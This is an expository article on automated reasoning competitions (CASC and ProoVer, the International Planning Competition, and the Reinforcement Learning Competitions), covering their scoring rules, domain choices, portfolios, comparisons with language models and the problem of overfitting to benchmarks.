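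The margin between provers also depends on where the problems come from. Sledgehammer is a tool in Isabelle, a program for writing computer-checked proofs. It passes small goals from the user's work to automatic provers. The Sledgehammer division uses such goals and, as Vampire's developers explain, a much shorter time limit to match. In 2025, Vampire 5.0 solved 434 of the 1,000 problems in this division and E solved 429. A mathematician who wanted this kind of help would have had little reason to prefer Vampire, despite its lead of 91 problems among the first-order theorems.

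The best evidence that these programs are useful outside the competition comes from the Equational Theories Project. Mathematicians took 4,694 simple algebraic laws and asked, for every pair, whether one implies the other, which makes about 22 million questions. *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project* (2025) reports that Vampire settled all but about a thousand of them, proving 8,173,585 implications and refuting 13,854,295. More than 99.9% of these answers came from the first two runs, which were very short. People had chosen the laws and the question, and both were already in an ideal form for a prover.

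In the same project, according to *ATPs usage*, the old Prover9 solved some problems that Vampire did not, at least with the settings the participants tried. One proof took Prover9 several hours at first, but 0.2 seconds with better settings. A skilled user can make that sort of difference, but CASC deliberately excludes the user by fixing the command line.

### Language models and Lean

Large language models now write proofs too, mostly in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They have produced results in research mathematics. Classical provers like Vampire apply fixed logical rules and search through enormous numbers of consequences. A language model instead learns from human writing what proofs look like and writes out a likely one, which Lean then accepts or rejects.

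The tests for the two are fairly similar. Each task in Vals AI's *ProofBench* gives the model a mathematical problem in ordinary language and a formal statement of it in Lean, and the model has to supply a proof that Lean accepts. As in CASC, people do the formalisation. However, the problems can be far closer to those mathematicians work on themselves. ByteDance's Seed Prover tops lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* with 45 solved, and the list includes the Liouville–Arnold theorem, a result about mechanical systems whose equations have enough conserved quantities to be solvable.

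These results don't show which approach is better, because the systems have not competed under the same rules. CASC runs entries on computers with eight-core processors and allows a few minutes for each problem, which rules out most large language models. Teams may run unranked demonstration entries on their own machines, but in 2026 every demonstration entry ran on the competition's computers.

A language model could also plan a proof and leave the small gaps to a prover, much as Isabelle's users do with Sledgehammer. *Lean on Vampire Proofs (Short Paper)* (Bodingbauer, Hajdu and colleagues, 2026) links Vampire's proofs to Lean. This matters for trust as well as convenience, because Vampire is a large, complicated program and could contain errors that its developers have missed.

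### A contest for proof checkers

CASC checks the structure of a proof, but a proof can have the right structure and still contain a step that does not follow. In 2026 CASC gained a companion contest, ProoVer, for programs that look for such errors. Julie Cailler and Simon Guilloud had proposed it a year earlier. In their slides, they gave "Trust ATP proofs" (proofs from automated theorem provers) as the main reason.

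Each checker receives 50 valid proofs and 50 "evil" ones, in which the organisers have planted errors, and has 30 seconds for each proof. In an evil version of the pub proof, the first step negates the conjecture twice, which gives the conjecture back, and two later steps each rely on the other. The conjecture is still true, so a checker that tested only whether it holds would miss both errors. Under the rules in ProoVer's *Proof Structure*, a checker may use a theorem prover to test whether a single step follows from the statements it cites, but not whether the whole conjecture follows. It must check the Skolemization steps itself. The organisers deliberately do not list every possible error in the rules.

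ProoVer's *System Design & Delivery* sets out the scoring:

| Proof | Checker's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | 2 |
| Good | Good | 1 |
| Either | Gives up | 0 |
| Good | Bad | −1 |
| Bad | Good | −10 |

A perfect checker would score 150, and one that accepted everything would score −450. If a checker assigns probability p to a proof being good, accepting it earns p − 10(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 10/11 (about 91%). Rejecting it earns 2(1 − p) − p, which is positive only if p is below two thirds. Between those values, giving up is the best choice. In the original proposal, the penalty for accepting a bad proof was only two points, so giving up would never have improved the expected score.

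The scoring still rewards a program that calls every proof bad without reading any. Such a program would score 100 − 50 = 50, a third of the maximum. Cailler and Guilloud had marked the penalty for rejecting a good proof to be increased, but the final rules left it at one point.

TU Wien Informatics reports that GAPT, developed at the same university as Vampire, won the award for best proof checker. FORSYTE's *Vampire & VaLeaDate successfully participated in the CASC competition at FLoC2026* (2026) reports that VaLeaDate, a checker from Vampire's group, was named Most Valuable Benchmark Contributor. If such checkers become reliable, CASC could use them to verify every step of the proofs it counts, and its scores would depend less on a sample of soundness tests.

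## The International Planning Competition

An automated planner searches for actions that lead from a starting situation to a goal, much as a theorem prover searches for a proof. For example, it might look for a series of truck journeys that delivers every parcel. The International Planning Competition (IPC) has compared planners since 1998. Researchers held it every two or three years at first, but have held it less often recently.

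### A problem with three blocks

*Automating the evaluation of planning systems* (Linares López, Jiménez and Helmert, 2013) illustrates the task with a gripper that moves blocks on a table. Block C starts on block A, with block B beside them. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

The planner receives the problem in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One file describes the domain, which is one kind of problem with its own objects, actions and rules. A second file lists the objects in this particular problem, the facts that hold at the start and the facts that must hold at the end. The domain has four actions, and all that the planner knows about the one called "unstack" is this:

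| | Unstack x from y |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | x is on y; x is clear; the gripper is empty |
| Facts that become true | the gripper holds x; y is clear |
| Facts that become false | x is on y; x is clear; the gripper is empty |
| Cost | 1 |

A block is clear if nothing is on it and the gripper is not holding it. The other three actions pick a block up from the table, put one down there, and stack one block on another. A planner can combine them into this plan:

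1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The plan costs 6. No plan is cheaper, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions.

Researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly. It defeats a planner that finishes one half of the goal before starting on the other. If the planner first puts A on B, it has to take A off again to move B. If it first puts B on C, it has to take the tower apart to reach A.

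Trying every possibility works for three blocks, which can stand in only 13 arrangements, but ten blocks can stand in about 59 million. Most modern planners therefore estimate how far each situation is from the goal and explore the most promising ones first, a method called heuristic search.

### The 1998 event

Drew McDermott organised the first competition so that researchers could compare planners on problems they all accepted, written in one notation. McDermott (2000) recalls in *The 1998 AI Planning Systems Competition* that this notation, PDDL, emerged from a rules committee's long discussions. According to the *Proceedings of the 2019 Workshop on the International Planning Competition* (2019), from ICAPS, the field's main conference, PDDL was meant to separate the "physics" of a domain from advice about how to solve problems in it. A planner that uses only the physics, with no code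 special to one domain, is domain-independent.

In June 1998 five teams ran their systems in Pittsburgh on domains they had not seen before. Nine or ten teams had declared an interest in the main track, but several could not adapt their programs to the required formats in time. Four of the five systems used all or part of a method called Graphplan, and the fifth, HSP, used heuristic search.

McDermott thought the event had partly achieved its goals. It confirmed substantial progress in some kinds of planning and allowed a qualitative comparison of methods, but an attempt to include other kinds of planning failed for technical and organisational reasons. The event also did not find "a clear-cut winner", according to the International Planning Competition's results page for 1998. Each planner's performance depended heavily on the domain, even though the planners were domain-independent, and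 this has complicated the rankings ever since.

### New tracks and a larger language

In 2000 the event attracted 15 competitors, according to the International Planning Competition's page for 2002. It also admitted hand-tailored systems, which people could supply with advice for each domain. Scores in that track depended partly on how well the developers understood the domain, so they were a weaker measure of how the program would perform in an unfamiliar one. The organisers kept the track in 2002 and then dropped it.

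For the 2002 event, Derek Long and Maria Fox extended PDDL to cover actions that take time and quantities such as fuel. They also introduced VAL, a program that checks whether a plan is valid, so nobody had to rely on a planner's own report. Later versions of the language added preferences, events at fixed times and action costs. But Linares López and colleagues point out that most entrants in 2011 still supported little more than the original basic language.

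From 2004 the organisers separated optimal planners, which guarantee the best possible plan, from satisficing planners, which may return any valid plan. They added a learning track in 2008 and an agile track for fast planning in 2014. The 2020 event covered only hierarchical planning, in which a system breaks large tasks into smaller ones by following recipes in the domain file. For example, to deliver a package, a truck must get to the package, pick it up, get to the destination and drop it off.

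*The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) describes the next event, which had a record five tracks. The classical track used seven new domains, including Rubik's Cube and the layout of circuits for quantum computers.

| Track, 2023 | What the system must do | Entries | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Reach a goal when every action has a certain outcome | 65 | Ragnarok (optimal), Scorpion Maidu and Levitron (satisficing), DecStar (agile) |
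| Numeric | Also reason about quantities | 6 | Versions of NLM-CutPlan |
| Hierarchical | Break tasks down by recipe | 11 | PandaDealer, where subtasks have a fixed order |
| Learning | Study easy problems, then solve harder ones from the same domain | 6 | GOFAI |
| Probabilistic and reinforcement learning | Earn as much reward as possible when outcomes are uncertain | 4 | DiSProD |

Before 2023, teams in the learning track received the domains and trained their systems themselves. In 2023 they submitted the learning program itself. The organisers ran it for up to 24 hours on about 100 easy problems per domain and then tested it on 90 unseen ones (30 easy, 30 medium and 30 hard). People could therefore no longer adjust what the program had learned.

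The 2026 event, in Dublin, again had a numeric track. Teams in that track had to submit source code before they knew the domains, and could enter at most two versions of a planner, which had to differ in substance. The event also introduced epistemic planning, in which actions, such as public announcements, can change what each agent knows as well as the physical facts. The International Epistemic Planning Competition created another language for these problems, EPDDL, because existing planners used incompatible languages or none, much as hierarchical planners had before 2020. LISV's *DEPTH récompensé lors de la première International Epistemic Planning Competition (IEPC 2026)* reports that DEPTH, a planner by Halim Djerroud, came second.

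### Three ways to score a plan

In the classical tracks of 2023, a planner earned between 0 and 1 point on each problem, and its score was the sum over all problems.

- **Optimal track:** 1 for an optimal plan found within 30 minutes, otherwise 0. The total is the planner's coverage, the number of problems it solves within the limits.
- **Satisficing track:** C\*/C, where C is the cost of the planner's cheapest plan within 30 minutes and C\* is the cost of a reference plan. If the reference plan costs 20 and the planner's costs 25, the score is 20/25 = 0.8.
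- **Agile track:** 1 − log(T)/log(300), where T is the time in seconds. A planner scores 1 if it finishes within a second and 0 if it has no plan after 300 seconds.

The speed score falls quickly at first. A plan found in 10 seconds scores 0.60, one found in 100 seconds scores 0.19, and one found at the time limit scores 0. Halving the time adds about 0.12, both from 200 seconds to 100 and from 4 to 2. Taitler and colleagues chose a logarithmic score because the difficulty of planning problems grows exponentially.

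The formulas can rank the same planners differently. Suppose one planner solves ten problems in a second each, and another solves those ten and five more but takes a minute on each. The slower planner wins 15 to 10 on coverage but loses 4.2 to 10 on speed, because each of its plans scores only 0.28.

The quality score has a less obvious weakness. In 2011, if the organisers did not know the optimal plan for a problem, they used the best plan known, which could come from an entrant. Linares López and colleagues, who took part in running that event's evaluation, call this practice problematic. The following invented example shows why. Planners A and B each solve two problems:

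| | Cost on problem 1 | Cost on problem 2 | Score | Score after C enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 32 | 20/20 + 24/32 = 1.75 | 20/20 + 12/32 = 1.375 |
| B | 25 | 24 | 20/25 + 24/24 = 1.80 | 20/25 + 12/24 = 1.30 |

Planner B leads planner A until planner C enters, fails on the first problem and solves the second at a cost of 12. C's plan changes the reference cost for the second problem, and A overtakes B although their own plans are the same. Jendrik Seipp argued at the 2019 ICAPS workshop that no metric should allow this. By 2023 the organisers had optimal reference plans for most problems and rarely had to rely on an entrant's plan. That year's probabilistic track still gave 1 point to the best result achieved, so its scores depended on who entered.

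### How much a win depends on the domains

The 2023 satisficing track was so close that the choice of domains decided the winner. The first column below shows the official scores, and each of the others shows the scores without one of the seven domains. Slitherlink is a logic puzzle, and Ricochet Robots is based on a board game.

| | Official score | Without Slitherlink | Without Ricochet Robots |
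|---|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu | 71.9 | 65.9 | 60.5 |
| Levitron | 71.8 | **67.8** | 60.4 |
| Fast Downward Stone Soup 2023 | 70.9 | 64.9 | **62.4** |
| LAMA, unranked | 68.8 | 63.8 | 59.0 |

All three ranked planners scored zero on another domain, Labyrinth, in which the agent moves through a maze that keeps changing. An entry far down the table had the best score there, 14.1 points. If the organisers had picked several domains like Labyrinth, the ranking might have been very different.

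In the optimal track, half of the 22 planners had little or no support for actions whose effects depend on the situation, which the Rubik's Cube domain required. CEGAR++, for example, scored zero in that domain and came fifth overall, but would have come second without it. Whether this is unfair depends on what the score is meant to measure. A user with such a problem needs a planner that can handle these actions, but the zero is weak evidence of how well CEGAR++ searches.

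Rankings also changed with the metric and time limit. Scorpion Maidu won the satisficing track, where planners had 30 minutes to improve their plans, but came fifth in the agile track, where they had five minutes and only speed counted. DecStar won the agile track and came eighth in the satisficing track. Teams could configure a planner differently for each track, so entries with the same name were not always identical.

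The hierarchical track had a similar result. In one of its subtracks, the planner TOAD had the best score in seven domains, two more than the winner, PandaDealer. But TOAD did badly elsewhere and solved nothing in three domains. PandaDealer won because it was reliable across domains, which is closer to general capability than winning a few by a wide margin.

Taitler and colleagues, who organised the 2023 event, caution against treating its winners as the state of the art and the other entries as obsolete. They write that the chosen domains do not represent all possible tasks, so the overall scores are "necessarily biased".

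### Winners that did not beat the baseline

The organisers also ran some older or standard planners as unranked baselines. One was LAMA, which had won in 2011. No entrant scored higher than LAMA in the agile track, and only three did in the satisficing track.

Other tracks had similar results. In the numeric satisficing track, no entrant improved on the baseline overall. GOFAI won the learning track with 508.5 of 900 points, but LAMA, which learned nothing about the domains, scored 517.6, and Fast Downward Stone Soup scored 574.1. GOFAI did match or beat an earlier learning system, a baseline from the 2014 learning track, in eight of the ten domains.

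The probabilistic track had a record 29 registrations, but only four teams passed the trial run. Three used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and none of the three made a final submission that the organisers could evaluate. DiSProD, which used planning, won as the only finisher, so its win is little evidence of how it compares with reinforcement learning. Counting ties, it had the best result on 18 of the 40 tasks, while the two modes of a planner that the organisers had provided to help teams get started were best on 15 and 10.

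### Twenty-five years of planners on the same problems

LAMA's success raises the question of whether planners have improved much since 2011. To find out, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Museum*, collected 29 leading planners from the events of 1998 to 2023 and got them to run on modern computers. They tested them on 42 domains from the events up to 2018, using problems large enough to be hard for current planners. They gave each planner 30 minutes per problem and measured coverage.

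The table below lists each planner that set a record. The last two columns compare the planner with the previous record holder on only the domains that the IPC introduced in the year of the planner's event.

| Event | Planner | Problems solved, all domains | Solved, that event's new domains | Previous record holder on the same domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | BlackBox 2 | 42 | 3 | – |
| 2000 | Fast Forward | 537 | 62 | 4 |
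| 2008 | LAMA (2008) | 644 | 118 | 119 |
| 2011 | LAMA (2011) | 781 | 122 | 101 |
| 2014 | Mercury | 819 | 64 | 67 |
| 2018 | Saarplan | 926 | 108 | 99 |
| 2023 | Levitron | 953 | – | – |

Lequen and colleagues conclude that progress since 2008 has been steady. The totals support this, though the gain from 2018 to 2023 was only 3%. Between 2000 and 2008, no planner in the collection beat Fast Forward, but the collection lacks some of its rivals because the IPC did not require teams to publish their code in those years.

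The last two columns suggest less progress. Developers preparing for an event could practise on the domains of earlier events but not on the new ones. If planners were improving generally, each record holder should beat its predecessor by about as much on the new domains as on the old. But LAMA in 2008 and Mercury in 2014 did slightly worse than their predecessors on the new domains. From 2008 to 2018, the four record holders together solved 412 problems from new domains and their predecessors solved 386, a gain of about 7% per event. On all domains, the gains ranged from 5% to 21%. Some of the measured progress may therefore be overfitting to familiar domains. The evidence is weak, because each event introduced only a few domains and some of the planners were designed to find high-quality plans rather than to solve as many problems as possible.

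Lequen and colleagues also found that some old planners still lead in particular domains. System R, from 2000, solved all 30 problems in the Scanalyzer domain, where almost no other planner solved more than 20. SimPlanner, from 2002, solved about twice as many problems in the Satellite domain as recent planners did.

### Research that follows the test

Linares López and colleagues write that researchers usually demonstrate progress by showing that a new planner does better than an existing one on IPC problems. This makes results comparable but also gives researchers a reason to work on whatever the IPC includes. In 1998 every competitor already had favourite domains that suited their planner.

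Lequen and colleagues left the SGPlan family of planners out of their collection because the 2008 entry had relied on knowledge of particular domains, which they confirmed by reading its source code. A hidden test gives little protection against this if organisers reuse a domain, since a planner can recognise the domain from its actions and switch to a method prepared for it.

The organisers have responded mainly by changing the domains and keeping them secret until the planners run. In 2023 all seven classical domains were new to the event, and the organisers say they chose them for practical interest without any particular planning technique in mind. They allowed teams to correct bugs after trial runs on some of the competition's problems, but reviewed each change to make sure that nobody was tuning a planner to those problems. They also released generators for six of the domains, so researchers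 can produce new problems and are not limited to the published ones. (The next section describes a reinforcement learning competition that made such generators central to its design.)

Even when the domains are new, planners can specialise by handling only the parts of PDDL that past events used. In 2023 the organisers deliberately wrote domains with neglected features, such as goals that require something to be false. They also produced a version of each domain without these features and counted whichever result was better. Very few planners could solve any of the original Slitherlink problems, but planners did much better on the simplified version. The puzzle was the same, so the difference came from how it was described. Linares López and colleagues note that even changing the order of the definitions in a PDDL file can alter a planner's performance.

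### Portfolios

Different planners do well on different domains, so a team can gain a lot by combining several in one entry, called a portfolio. A portfolio divides its running time among existing solvers or picks one for each problem.

Suppose solver A can solve 60 problems and solver B can solve 50, with 30 in common. If each solves nearly everything it can within 15 minutes, a portfolio that gives each 15 minutes will solve close to 60 + 50 − 30 = 80. The gain is larger when the solvers overlap less. Lequen and colleagues measure overlap by dividing the number of problems both planners solve by the number that at least one solves, which here gives 30/80, about 0.38. They suggest looking for pairs of planners with very low values when building a portfolio.

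In 2023, 25 of the 65 classical entries were self-described portfolios, and portfolios won both the optimal and satisficing tracks. Ragnarok, the optimal winner, combined several kinds of search. It had the highest score in four of the seven domains and was one problem short of the highest score in the other three.

Taitler and colleagues report two main criticisms of portfolios. The first is that their entrants get credit for other people's work, since a portfolio that combines planners A and B can beat A even if A solves most of the problems. The second is that researchers learn less from a portfolio's win than from a single method's. The organisers allowed portfolios anyway because they saw no clear line between a portfolio and a planner with several methods built in. LAMA, for example, runs several searches but is not usually called a portfolio. Any definition would also encourage teams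 to design planners that fell just outside it. These are good reasons not to ban portfolios, but they do not answer either criticism. The rules for the 2026 epistemic track at least require teams to credit the developers of the planners they combine and to get their permission.

A portfolio could do better still if it always chose the right planner and gave it all the available time. In the 2023 hierarchical track, the organisers calculated that a system that picked the best planner for each domain would have solved 590 problems with fixed-order tasks, about 8% more than the 545 solved by the best real planner. A system that chose separately for each problem might do even better.

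Some systems learn to make this choice from the results of past runs. One of them, Delfi, turned each problem into an image, used a neural network to choose a planner based on that image, and won the optimal track in 2018. An entry called Hapori Delfi did much worse in 2023, solving 41 problems while a baseline that searched blindly, with no estimate of the distance to the goal, solved 50. Rubik's Cube accounts for most of the gap, since Hapori Delfi solved none of those problems and the blind search solved eight. Entirely new domains probably hurt a learned selector more than other systems, because it has no past results for them. However, another selector-based entry, Hapori IBaCoP2, scored 67.7 in the satisficing track, close to LAMA.

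Michael Katz and Silvan Sievers proposed a separate track for planner selection in *Democratizing Usage of Planning Systems by Facilitating Research in Algorithm Selection* (2019). The organisers would supply the planners and data on their past performance, and teams would compete only on how well they chose. This would also address the complaint about credit, because every team would choose from the same planners.

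### Language models on the competition's domains

In 2023 several studies found that large language models could not reliably solve even simple planning problems. This is no longer true of the best models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested seven models on eight domains from the 2023 learning track. They generated 45 new problems for each domain, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen the solutions in training. PlanBench, an earlier benchmark, had used at most five blocks in its block-stacking problems. The new problems had up to 477 blocks and could need plans of more than 1,000 steps.

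Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and could not use tools, such as a program to run its own search. VAL checked every plan. For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu for up to 30 minutes per problem.

They also gave the models a second version of each problem, in which random strings replaced the names of all objects, facts and actions. A model that relied on knowing what "truck" and "drive" mean would fail on this version. The change would not affect a classical planner, because it ignores what the names mean.

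| System | Solved with plain names, of 360 | Solved with obscured names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

With plain names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than any of the planners, and with obscured names it came within three problems of Scorpion Maidu's total. The result is more credible because Corrêa and Seipp helped write Scorpion Maidu, so they had no obvious reason to favour the language models.

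Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 problems depends on the choice of domains, as the official rankings do. It and Scorpion Maidu each did better in four of the eight domains. Gemini's largest lead was in Childsnack, where the task is to make and serve sandwiches to children with allergies. It solved 44 problems there, and Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In Rovers, where planetary vehicles collect samples and send back data, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu 31. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would have led by 211 to 201. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the models do especially well in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats.

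Chance may also have affected the results, since each model had only one attempt per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 30 Transport problems with plain names and 34 with obscured ones, although obscuring the names should not make a problem easier. A lead of 11 problems out of 360 is too small to establish that the leading model is the better planner on these domains. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 is far too large to be due to chance.

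Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that, even with the names obscured, it regularly recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure. It might therefore have drawn on solutions or advice in its training data, which probably includes these well-known domains. But it never identified the other four domains, and with the names obscured it solved seven fewer problems in each group of four. If its success had depended mainly on recognition, the drop should have been far larger in the domains it did not recognise.

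This is better evidence of general capability than a classical planner's score. A planner can take any problem written in PDDL but can do nothing else, while the language models also answer questions and write programs. However, all eight domains were public, and the test included no entirely new domain like those the IPC's organisers write for each event. A model's developers may also have trained it on planning problems.

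The comparison does not account for computing resources. The classical planners ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and usually needed only seconds for the problems they solved. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. A company that has to solve thousands of routing problems a day, and already has them written in PDDL, would still have good reason to use a classical planner.

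Corrêa and colleagues tested only satisficing planning, where any valid plan counts. A language model can propose a good plan, but optimal planning also requires a guarantee that no better plan exists. Classical planners provide this guarantee through systematic search and still have a decisive advantage in optimal planning.

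## The Reinforcement Learning Competition

A planner in the IPC receives a complete description of what each action does, whereas a reinforcement learning (RL) program has to find this out by acting. The program, called an agent, repeatedly observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Its aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time.

In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car sits in a valley and has to reach the top of one side. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The agent loses a point at every step until the car reaches the top, so at first the rewards give it no basis for choosing one action over another.

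Reinforcement learning agents are hard to test fairly, partly because their actions determine what data they get. An agent flying a helicopter, for example, learns about sharp tilts only by trying them, and it may crash when it does. DARPA's speech researchers could give every group the same recordings, but organisers of a reinforcement learning contest have to run each agent in the environment, which is usually a simulator. If the simulator is public, designers can practise on it as often as they like.

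A designer can also build the solution into the agent. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a "learning algorithm" for Mountain Car that uses the best known strategy from the start and never changes it. No other agent could beat it on that problem, even though it cannot learn.

### The events from 2006 to 2014

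RL researchers had held two competitive meetings before the First Annual Reinforcement Learning Competition, which ended with a workshop in December 2006. The competition included a pentathlon across five domains, according to White's *The First Annual Reinforcement Learning Competition*.

The events relied on RL-Glue, shared software developed at the University of Alberta. RL-Glue separates the agent from the environment and from a third program that runs the experiment. At each step it passes an observation and a reward to the agent, and passes the agent's action back to the environment. Every environment uses the same few commands, so organisers can replace one environment with another without changing the agent's code. PDDL similarly gives planners a common language, but a PDDL file also contains the rules of the problem, while an RL-Glue agent receives only observations and rewards.

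The organisers redesigned the evaluation for the 2008 event, which began in November 2007 and ended in Helsinki the following July. They wanted to encourage robust learning methods, which earlier events had not done systematically (Whiteson, Tanner and White, *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition*, 2010). The 2009 event kept the new framework and changed the tasks, according to *The Reinforcement Learning Competitions* (2010). An event in 2014 again included a helicopter task and a polyathlon, in which one agent faces a series of unrelated problems. The fields could be small, with only six entries completing the helicopter test in 2008.

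### Six domains and three phases

The programme for the final workshop, ICML's *Second Annual Reinforcement Learning Competition* (2008), lists six domains:

| Domain | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Drives an underpowered car out of a valley |
| Tetris | Places falling pieces to complete rows, which then disappear |
| Helicopter | Keeps a simulated helicopter close to a fixed point |
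| Keepaway | Keeps the ball from opponents in simulated football |
| Real-time strategy | Commands units in a battle game |
| Polyathlon | Faces a series of unrelated tasks without being told which |

In the training phase, teams practised on sample versions of each task. In the proving phase, they ran their agents on hidden versions, and the results appeared on a leaderboard. The testing phase used other hidden versions and decided the ranking. In Tetris, for example, the organisers used ten versions for proving and ten more for testing (Tanner 2008, *First Dump of the Secret Code*). Tuning an agent to the leaderboard therefore gave a team no direct practice on the final test. Brian Tanner, one of the organisers, published the hidden code a few days after the awards.

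The versions came from what the organisers called generalised domains. A generalised domain is a set of environments with a probability of drawing each one. The organisers drew an environment for each test run and scored an agent by its average over the runs. In Tetris, the board size, the mix of pieces and the points for completing several rows at once could vary. In the helicopter task, the wind varied.

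### A drone in an unknown wind

Suppose a simplified version of the helicopter task requires a drone to stay still for 100 seconds. The wind pushes it with a constant strength w, which the organisers draw uniformly at random from the whole numbers between −5 and 5, inclusive. Each second, the agent chooses a thrust a against the wind. The drone drifts by w − a, and the agent loses (w − a)² points.

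The first agent's designer practised only in a wind of 3, so that agent always uses a thrust of 3. The second agent always uses 0. The third tries −4, 0 and 4 for a second each and keeps whichever worked best. The fourth uses 0 for one second, measures how far the drone drifts, and then uses the thrust that cancels the wind.

| Agent | Score in a wind of 3 | Average score over all 11 winds |
|---|---|---|
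| Always 3 | 0 | −1,900 |
| Always 0 | −900 | −1,000 |
| Tries three thrusts, keeps the best | −156 | −185 |
| Measures the drift, then cancels it | −9 | −10 |

The agent that never learns comes first in a test with a wind of 3, but last over all the winds, because it then loses an average of 10 + 3² = 19 points per second (10 is the average of w²). More practice would not help its designer predict which wind the organisers would draw.

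Even the best agent can measure the wind in a second only because its designer knew that the wind was constant and that drift equals wind minus thrust. If the wind changed every few seconds, the agent would have to keep measuring it.

### Ten prepared pilots

The winning helicopter entry of 2008 worked much like the agent that tries three thrusts, but its task was far harder. Each flight lasted ten simulated minutes. The agent set four controls ten times a second, using nine measurements of the helicopter's position and movement. The penalty for a crash equaled the points the agent would have lost by flying as badly as possible for the rest of the flight.

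The organisers gave teams ten sample winds. The winning team used an evolutionary method to prepare a separate controller for each, making random changes to a neural network and keeping the versions that flew best. Preparing each controller took tens of thousands of simulated flights, but each test run allowed only 1,000, and every bad one counted against the score. So in each new wind the entry tried each of its ten controllers for one flight and used the best for the other 990.

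Every rival lost at least 100 times as many points as the winner. A team from the Complutense University of Madrid did much more of its learning during the test, starting from a safe controller that came with the competition software and making only small changes to it. The team kept pace with the winner for about the first third of the test, but it crashed three times and finished fourth.

The winning agent adapted to each wind, which a single fixed controller could not have done, but nearly all of its learning took place before the test. During the test it only had to choose among ten controllers. This worked because none of the ten had crashed in any of the sample winds.

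In 2009 the organisers made the wind rise and fall during the flight. When the same team tried its earlier method on that year's sample winds, the helicopter crashed in about 10% of runs. A safer method, which learned a model of the helicopter's movement during the run, did not crash in 80 runs but flew less accurately. It lost about 448 points per flight, compared with about 216 for the prepared controllers in the runs without a crash. The team entered a combination of the two methods, which had the best score in 19 of the 20 test runs. It crashed in the other run and came second overall.

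### Tetris and the value of good features

Thiery and Scherrer won the 2008 Tetris event with a program they describe in *Building Controllers for Tetris* (2009). For each piece, the program scored the board that would result from every position and rotation. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as the number of holes (empty cells with a full cell above them) and the height at which the piece landed.

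People had designed the features. Six came from Pierre Dellacherie, who had built the best earlier controller and set its weights by trial and error. Thiery and Scherrer added some of their own, including one that favored surfaces varied enough to fit any piece without leaving a hole. They set the weights with the cross-entropy method, which tries many random sets of weights, keeps those that play best and draws new sets close to them. The teams in second and third place also used this method.

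On the standard board, Thiery and Scherrer's controller completed about 35 million rows per game, while the reinforcement learning methods they reviewed mostly completed a few thousand. The cross-entropy method had reached about 350,000 with the same features that some of the RL methods used, so part of the gap was due to the optimisation method. But Dellacherie's hand-tuned weights had done better still, and Thiery and Scherrer believe that their own choice of features determined the outcome of the competition.

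Some of these comparisons are unreliable because researchers used slightly different rules. In Thiery and Scherrer's simulator, Dellacherie's controller completed about 5.2 million rows when it was barred from ending the game if any other move was available. Without that restriction it completed 850,000. The scores also vary so much that even an average over 100 games has a margin of error of about 20%. The 2008 event reduced the role of luck by counting points over a fixed number of steps. Losing a game carried no penalty except having to start again with an empty board.

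Sarjant (2008), in *BibTeX entry*, a discussion on the competition's mailing list, objected that agents had unlimited computing time, which let a team enter something close to a fixed strategy. Tanner replied that the organisers had foreseen this and had decided not to limit computation. He accepted that their version of Tetris did not force anyone to use conventional reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can do well at Tetris despite the 2008 result. In 2013 an RL method matched the cross-entropy method on the standard board using about a sixth as many simulated moves. But the method that won in 2008 relied heavily on what people already knew about Tetris. Changing the board size did little to prevent this, since holes are bad at any size.

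### The polyathlon

The polyathlon made such knowledge much harder to use. According to Agencia SINC's *Un modelo computacional desarrollado en la FIUPM gana la competición internacional* (2008), the winning agent had to learn 14 problems without any information about what they were. They ranged from a game of cat and mouse to Acrobot, in which the agent swings a two-part robot upright. The organisers also added a lot of noise to the agent's observations and actions.

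The winner was kNN-TD, developed by José Antonio Martín H. and colleagues at the Technical University of Madrid. "TD" stands for temporal difference, a way of learning from the gap between successive predictions. Suppose the agent expects 10 more points from its current situation. It acts, receives 1 point and now expects 12 more. That makes 13 in total, so it moves its earlier estimate part of the way towards 13, for example to 10.3.

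An agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so it also has to generalise. With k-nearest neighbours (kNN), the agent stores estimates for a number of reference situations and judges a new one by combining the estimates for the few most similar to it. This works without knowledge of the particular task, as long as similar observations usually call for similar actions.

Of the 2008 events, the polyathlon came closest to testing general capability. Its result is still limited evidence, partly because teams could guess that the organisers would use familiar research problems such as Acrobot.

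### The argument about environment overfitting

The organisers explained the reasoning behind these designs most fully in a later paper by Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. The paper distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. In data overfitting, what a program has learned fits its training examples too closely. In environment overfitting, the designer has fitted the learning method itself to the test environment, so it does badly in other environments for which it was intended. Testing on fresh data from the same simulator does not reveal environment overfitting.

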